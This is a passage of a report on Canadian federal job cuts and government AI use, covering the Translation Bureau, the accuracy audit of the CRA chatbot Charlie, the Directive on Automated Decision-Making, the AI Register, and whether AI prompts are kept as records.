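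The federal public service is shrinking quickly. *Size of federal public service drops by 12,600 jobs* (Pringle, 2026) reported that it had 345,282 employees in March 2026, about 12,700 fewer than a year earlier. In September, the parliamentary budget officer counted more than 23,000 fewer employees than two years before, according to *Federal public service has lost 23,000 staffers in two years* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Around two-thirds of the lost jobs belonged to term employees, students and casual workers, whom departments can let go without the formal layoff process. The CRA and ESDC lost the most staff, while National Defence and the Communications Security Establishment were among those that grew. That pattern partly reflects the government's priorities, whatever part AI played.

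The Government of Canada's *Workforce reductions in the federal public service* has the latest official count, which covers the core public service up to 14 October 2026. Departments had identified 17,977 positions to eliminate, plus 832 executive ones. The total exceeds 16,000 partly because it includes positions that were already vacant. Departments had also sent 25,368 letters warning employees that the government might no longer need their services. Many of these employees will stay. Of the 3,159 employees who had to compete to keep their jobs, 1,120 had succeeded, 479 had failed and 1,560 were still waiting. The government attributes all these reductions to the spending review and does not mention AI.

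However, AI was part of the review. In May 2026 a government speaker told the House of Commons that departments had looked for ways to work more efficiently with technologies such as AI "where it makes sense", according to openparliament.ca. The Government of Canada's *Comprehensive expenditure review* (2025), an annex to the 2025 budget, lists AI among the ways several departments will save money. It gives the savings in dollars and does not link any number of jobs to AI.

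In the annex, AI's role also varies by organization. Public Safety Canada is to automate tasks "to achieve savings", which comes closest to replacing staff. The CRA expects automation to halve the repetitive work in part of its risk scoring, but plans to move the freed staff to complex cases and unpaid tax. The regional development agencies are not making cuts because of AI, but hope that AI and simpler processes will limit the effect of the cuts on their clients.

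If AI were driving the cuts, departments that plan to save money with it should be cutting more than the others. The official figures show no clear pattern of that kind.

| Department | Non-executive positions to be cut | Share of staff | Role of AI in the 2025 savings plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Safety | 346 | 19% | Automate tasks |
| ISED | 901 | 14% | None named |
| ESDC | 5,313 | 12% | Streamline and automate internal processes |
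| Statistics Canada | 887 | 12% | Build on earlier AI investments |
| Health Canada | 1,056 | 11% | None named |
| Global Affairs | 780 | 10% | None named |
| Shared Services Canada | 448 | 5% | Automate repetitive tasks and IT support |
| Justice | 197 | 4% | Help meet growing demand for legal services |

The average across the core public service is about 8 per cent. This is a rough comparison, because a department can use AI without naming it in a budget. For example, Solomon's own department, ISED, is buying Cohere's North while eliminating about one position in seven, and the government does not link the purchase to the cuts.

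ESDC accounts for almost a third of the positions on the list, and AI comes first among its planned efficiencies. But most of its 5,313 listed positions must be disappearing for other reasons, such as the end of programs or of temporary funding. At $100,000 a year each, which is probably low, those positions cost more than $530 million a year. ESDC expects to save about $102 million a year by 2028–29 from modernizing its operations, and that apparently includes smaller offices, fewer consultants and less travel as well as AI.

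The official count leaves out the CRA. In late October, PSAC reported that 534 of its members there had received notice that their positions could be cut. It is unclear whether AI played any part in the notices, so they do not answer Mahal's question about the chatbot.

The November 2026 budget continued both policies. According to Pringle, the government said it was "on track" to cut the public service by 10 per cent by 2029, and it created the $1 billion technology fund to make the public service "more productive". In the passages he quotes, the government does not attribute any of the job cuts to the fund. PSAC responded in *Budget 2026* that the government keeps cutting the workers who would have to deliver what it promises.

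The government has pursued 28,000 job cuts and the use of AI at scale at the same time, but it has not published a plan in which one leads to the other. Some critics go further than the evidence. The Canadian Union of Public Employees says in *Budget 2025* that the Liberals "plan to replace workers with AI", and an April 2026 commentary in Policy Options presented the job cuts and AI as parts of one plan to cut costs.

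It is also possible that the cuts are coming first and departments will have to use AI to fill the gaps. By September the government had approved more than 9,400 employees for early retirement, and the program's terms depend on age and service, not on whether AI can do the work. If departments do not replace these people, their colleagues will have more to do and more reason to rely on whatever tools they have.

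### The Translation Bureau

The clearest official link between AI and fewer jobs predates Solomon's appointment. In March 2025, The Canadian Press' *Federal union concerned about planned cuts to Translation Bureau* (2025) described a business plan under which the Translation Bureau would lose 339 employees over five years by not replacing people who left. In *Canadian government undermines French language with reckless Translation Bureau cuts* (2025), the translators' union, the Canadian Association of Professional Employees (CAPE), put the loss at nearly a quarter of the staff and predicted that translators would have to work faster and that the quality of French texts would suffer.

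According to the version of the story on CFJC Today, the plan's drafters noted that departments were turning to free online translators or paying for their own AI tools. The number of words the bureau handled fell by 7.8 per cent in 2023–24, and officials expected a further drop of 9.4 per cent the next year. They attributed the expected drop to cuts to departments' spending, higher charges for the bureau's services and the spread of machine translation, but did not say how much each contributed.

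AI was an acknowledged cause of the planned job cuts at the bureau, but not the only one. Departments stopped sending the bureau work, and it planned to cut the jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled, without layoffs. Other parts of government could lose jobs to AI in the same way, and a count of layoff notices would miss those losses.

To show that AI had replaced public servants, a department would have to name the positions it no longer needs and the system that now does the work. It would also need figures for workload, staff and waiting times from before and after it introduced the system, ideally with the same figures from a similar office that didn't introduce it. The notices that management must give PSAC under Article 24 would help, because they should list the changes that managers expected to affect jobs. AI would be a credible explanation if staff numbers fell while the office handled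 as much work as before, at the same quality. If waiting times rose instead, the department would have cut the service rather than replaced staff with AI.

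## Accuracy, records and public scrutiny

At the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 5 February 2026, Conservative MP Michael Barrett asked Solomon about Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot. Barrett said it had cost taxpayers $18 million and had given wrong information 66 per cent of the time, and asked whether that was acceptable. According to the committee transcript, Solomon replied that Canadians "demand the highest standards" and that the government had rigorous rules for buying technology. Barrett then suggested that the minister must consider 34 per cent accuracy unacceptable. Solomon said the goal was to serve Canadians with the highest accuracy, but never directly called that rate unacceptable.

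He had a better defence than the one he gave, because the 66 per cent figure rests on six questions.

### The audit of Charlie

The figure comes from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), an audit mainly of telephone service. Between February and May 2025 the auditors placed 167 calls to the agency's staff. They also asked Charlie six tax questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. It answered two correctly, while other public AI tools, which the auditors did not name, answered five correctly.

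Six questions are too few to give a reliable accuracy rate. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random from what people ask, two right answers would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent. Auditor General Karen Hogan also told MPs that Charlie held only general information on personal income tax and so struggled with business questions, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. If it failed both business questions, it got two of the other four right. That is still a poor score for a tax authority, and a shopkeeper had no reason to know which topics Charlie was built to cover.

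The agency's employees did not do well either. The auditors tested them with general questions, then listened to a sample of 153 recorded calls from real taxpayers. The table gives the share of accurate answers.

| Subject | General questions, test calls | General questions, recorded calls | Questions about the caller's account, recorded calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
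| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Charlie answered one in three questions correctly, and agents did worse on the test calls about individual taxes. But Charlie handles only general questions, on which agents were usually weakest, and about 80 per cent of the calls agents answer concern the caller's own account. A chatbot that matched agents on general questions could take over only a small part of their work.

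The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings. Its briefing for the public accounts committee, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), called the 167 test calls a small sample and said the Auditor General had confirmed the agency's own accuracy rate of 94 per cent on account questions. The auditors' numbers support that rate for individual taxes and benefits but not for business taxes. Hogan made no recommendation about Charlie and told MPs it was up to management to decide whether to improve or scrap it.

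The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) chose to improve Charlie, its chatbot. The auditors had tested a rule-based version, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). Its successor uses generative AI to compose replies, and in November 2025 the agency planned to expand its sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000. Nardi (2025) reported in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* that the CRA told Parliament the new version was about 90 per cent accurate in tests before its release. The agency added that it would have to review every transcript to determine exactly how many questions the chatbot had since answered correctly.

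Tax specialists could get a good estimate by marking a random sample of a few hundred conversations, so an exact count is unnecessary. The government did something similar with AI Answers, a trial service that answers questions about federal programs. According to the Government of Canada (2025), the service took 7,851 questions over three trials, and experts evaluated 30 per cent of them. Accuracy rose from 94 to 96.7 per cent. Officials ran those trials themselves, but the results are much stronger evidence than six questions.

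The remaining errors still matter because the CRA answers so many questions. Its chatbot answered more than 657,000 between 23 February and 30 April 2026, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). If the 90 per cent accuracy rate held, about 66,000 of those answers were wrong. Taxpayers who act on incorrect information from the agency can ask it to cancel the resulting penalties and interest, but it has discretion to refuse.

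The complaint about Charlie's $18 million cost is weaker than it sounds. The total covers spending since 2018–19, about three-quarters of it on salaries. People asked Charlie more than 18 million questions over nearly six years, so each cost about a dollar, which would be good value if the answers were right.

### What the directive requires

Solomon told Barrett that the Treasury Board had principles for automated decisions and guides for using generative AI. The main binding rules, in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, do not apply to Charlie. The CRA's statute exempts the agency, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Even in a department that the directive covers, a chatbot that only directs people to government websites is out of scope, because it does not help make decisions about them. *The CRA says it's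 using AI* (Rana, 2026) reports that the CRA used 19 AI systems in April 2026, though not for decisions on personal tax returns.

A system at Employment and Social Development Canada shows how the directive works where it does apply. The department has a backlog of employment insurance claims to recalculate, and it uses machine learning to pick out those where a recalculation would change nothing. The directive covers a system that meets five conditions:

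- A covered department uses it. About 97 federal institutions qualify, and ESDC is one of them.
- The department built or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly changed it since.
- It plays a part in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The amount of someone's benefit is such a decision.
- It replaces or assists human judgment. A program that only checks whether an applicant is 18 would not count, but a model that estimates which claims will change does.
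- It is in use on real cases. A pilot counts if its results affect real people.

If the system dates from after April 2020, it probably meets all five. Having an officer make the final decision would not exempt it, since the directive also covers a score, summary or recommendation that the officer reads before deciding. This is the directive's greatest strength, because much government AI works this way.

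ESDC must then complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it starts using the system. The assessment is an online questionnaire about the system's design, its data, the type of decision and the likely effects. Answers are weighted, and the total score places the system at one of four levels. The requirements below come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which predates the June 2025 version.

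| Level | Likely effect of a decision | Who may make it | Staff training | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none, brief | The system alone | None | None |
| 2 | Moderate, short-term | The system alone | Written documentation | None |
| 3 | High, hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | Head of the department |
| 4 | Very high, irreversible | A person makes the final decision | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

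The insurance system could plausibly be rated Level 2, because a mistake could cost a claimant money but the department could correct it later. At that level, ESDC would have to consult at least one qualified expert and publish the review or a summary. It would also have to examine how the system affects different groups and post a plain-language notice that it uses automation. At every level, a department must test for bias and monitor results. But Level 2 would not require an official to decide each claim.

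At the higher levels, a department must explain a decision that denies someone a benefit. This duty may not help the claimants who need it most, because if the system wrongly marks a claim as unchanged, the claimant may never receive a refusal they can question.

Departments also do much of the checking themselves. They answer the questionnaire about their own systems and choose the experts who review those systems, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A contractor with the right specialization can be the reviewer. The directive requires departments to tell people about any existing way to challenge a decision, but it does not create a new one.

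### The AI Register

Solomon also cited the AI Register, which does include the CRA. The register opened with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). An entry names the system, describes what it does, and shows who uses it, who developed it, what data it draws on and whether it is in use. It also has a field for the personal information banks involved, the government's catalogued collections of personal records.

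Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analyzed all 409 entries and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for use inside government, 39 per cent were in production and 44 per cent were in development. Outside vendors had supplied 38 per cent of the systems, including 46 from Microsoft, although the government hoped to buy Canadian. About a fifth of the entries reported using personal information. One, a Canada Border Services Agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods, drew on 28 personal information banks.

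The omissions were more troubling. Almost a quarter of entries did not specify their data, and others gave only phrases such as "internal documents". Departments rarely described how they trained staff to interpret a system's output or recognize its failures. Many entries mentioned no risks or limits. The entry for an ESDC system that verifies identity documents emphasized near-immediate results and described the difficult cases only with the phrase "when certain criteria are met". It did not state how often the system fails or what happens to people whose documents it rejects.

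Das and colleagues studied the register's entries, not the systems, so an entry that omits training does not prove that staff received none. Some of the information they wanted may appear in the published impact assessments, but those exist only for systems under the directive, and the government had promised fuller entries in the register itself.

A second version is due by the end of 2026. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026), it is meant to incorporate users' comments, and officials reported "substantial progress" in June. The commitment also covers measures of success and the steps taken to find and reduce bias. Error rates would most help the public judge systems already in use.

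### Prompts, drafts and access to information

Barrett also asked for a guarantee that every AI system in government would keep an audit trail. When officials email each other, he argued, someone can later request the emails and see how they reached a decision. But if an official has an AI system write a document and prints the result, he said, the record of how it was written could disappear immediately or within 15 days. He linked this to what he described as government plans to keep emails and instant messages for less time.

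Solomon did not give the guarantee. He replied that "all records of business value are retained" and that transitory records are not.

This distinction is older than generative AI. A record has business value if it documents a decision, as the minutes of a meeting that settled a policy do, or if it helps a department run its programs and account for them. Transitory records, such as emails that arrange a meeting, are useful only for a short time, for instance to finish a routine task or prepare a later document. Officials can delete these records when they no longer need them.

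Prompts and early drafts could easily be treated as transitory records. The right of access to information applies to records that a department still holds, so a request made after an official deletes a prompt will not retrieve it. Yet the prompt may be the best evidence of what the official wanted. If an official asks a chatbot to summarize a file and leave out the objections, the briefing note will not show that instruction. The national AI consultation raises the same problem, because Solomon's department disclosed which models it used but not the prompts.

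Keeping every prompt would be excessive. Public servants use these tools to fix grammar and find synonyms, and a permanent log of everything they type would create privacy problems. A better rule would require them to keep the prompt and the output whenever AI shapes advice to a minister or a decision about a person. The existing distinction arguably supports this, since such a prompt helps to document the decision. But the employee who typed the prompt may have to judge whether it does, possibly in a hurry and with some interest in the answer.

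The directive closes part of the gap by requiring departments to document the decisions of the automated systems it covers. However, under the government's guide, the directive does not cover brainstorming or drafting documents when this does not affect anyone's rights or interests. A document like the one Barrett printed would often fall into that category, so the rules Solomon cited do not settle Barrett's complaint.

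AI may also affect how departments answer access requests. In its June 2026 note for Ali, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat cited heavy workloads as a reason to automate more of the process. It said it had not adopted AI to suggest or apply redactions, and departments did not use AI to decide which legal exemptions apply. National Defence, the procurement department and Transport Canada had "explored" tools that assist with redaction. The Secretariat said access specialists review every file, whatever technology is used.

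That assurance is useful, but how useful depends on how the review works. A specialist with thousands of pages and a deadline may accept most of a tool's suggestions, so the public will see less if the tool suggests too many redactions. Barrett complained that some people wait years for an answer, and faster processing would still help them. Since a refusal affects a legal right, a redaction tool in regular use should probably fall under the directive, which would at least require the department to publish an assessment. The Secretariat says it is emphasizing compliance with the directive in its pilot projects.

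### The case for outside oversight

Researchers were tracking federal AI before the government had a register. Joanna Redden, an associate professor at Western University, compiled a public database of hundreds of federal uses, according to Global News. Her earlier research on public-sector data systems relied partly on freedom-of-information requests. Das and colleagues cite that research as evidence that such systems are hard to trace when departments disclose little and document their work inconsistently. Such research will become harder if prompts and drafts are not kept.

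The register addresses some of that criticism, but Das and colleagues warn that a register can offer "visibility without contestability", meaning that a person may learn that a department uses a system and still have no way to challenge it. They want registers to treat AI as part of a decision that people can dispute, and to show where officials exercise discretion and how much uncertainty remains.

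There is a good argument for going further and giving an independent body the power to inspect systems and order changes. At present the Treasury Board writes the directive, promotes the use of AI and decides the consequences when a department breaks the rules. The public learned of Charlie's weakness because the Auditor General, who reports to Parliament, tested the chatbot from outside. The CRA's own measurements for a time put its accuracy at 70 per cent, but Nardi found that figure in documents the government tabled after the audit.

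The government encourages exempt bodies to follow the directive voluntarily, but experience with cybersecurity suggests that some would not. Hogan told MPs that about 64 per cent of the 119 federal organizations free to decline the government's protective sensors had opted in. Uptake of the directive could be lower, because an organization may have more reason to avoid a public assessment of its AI than to decline free protection against hackers.

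The government responds that it already has binding rules, a public register and human review, and that it is updating the law. Solomon told the ethics committee that trust "must underpin everything we do" and that modernizing privacy law was part of his job. The government is also reviewing the Privacy Act, which governs how federal institutions handle personal information. A stronger act could give people more control over the data these systems use, but it would do less to address errors such as a chatbot giving wrong tax advice to someone who shared no personal information.
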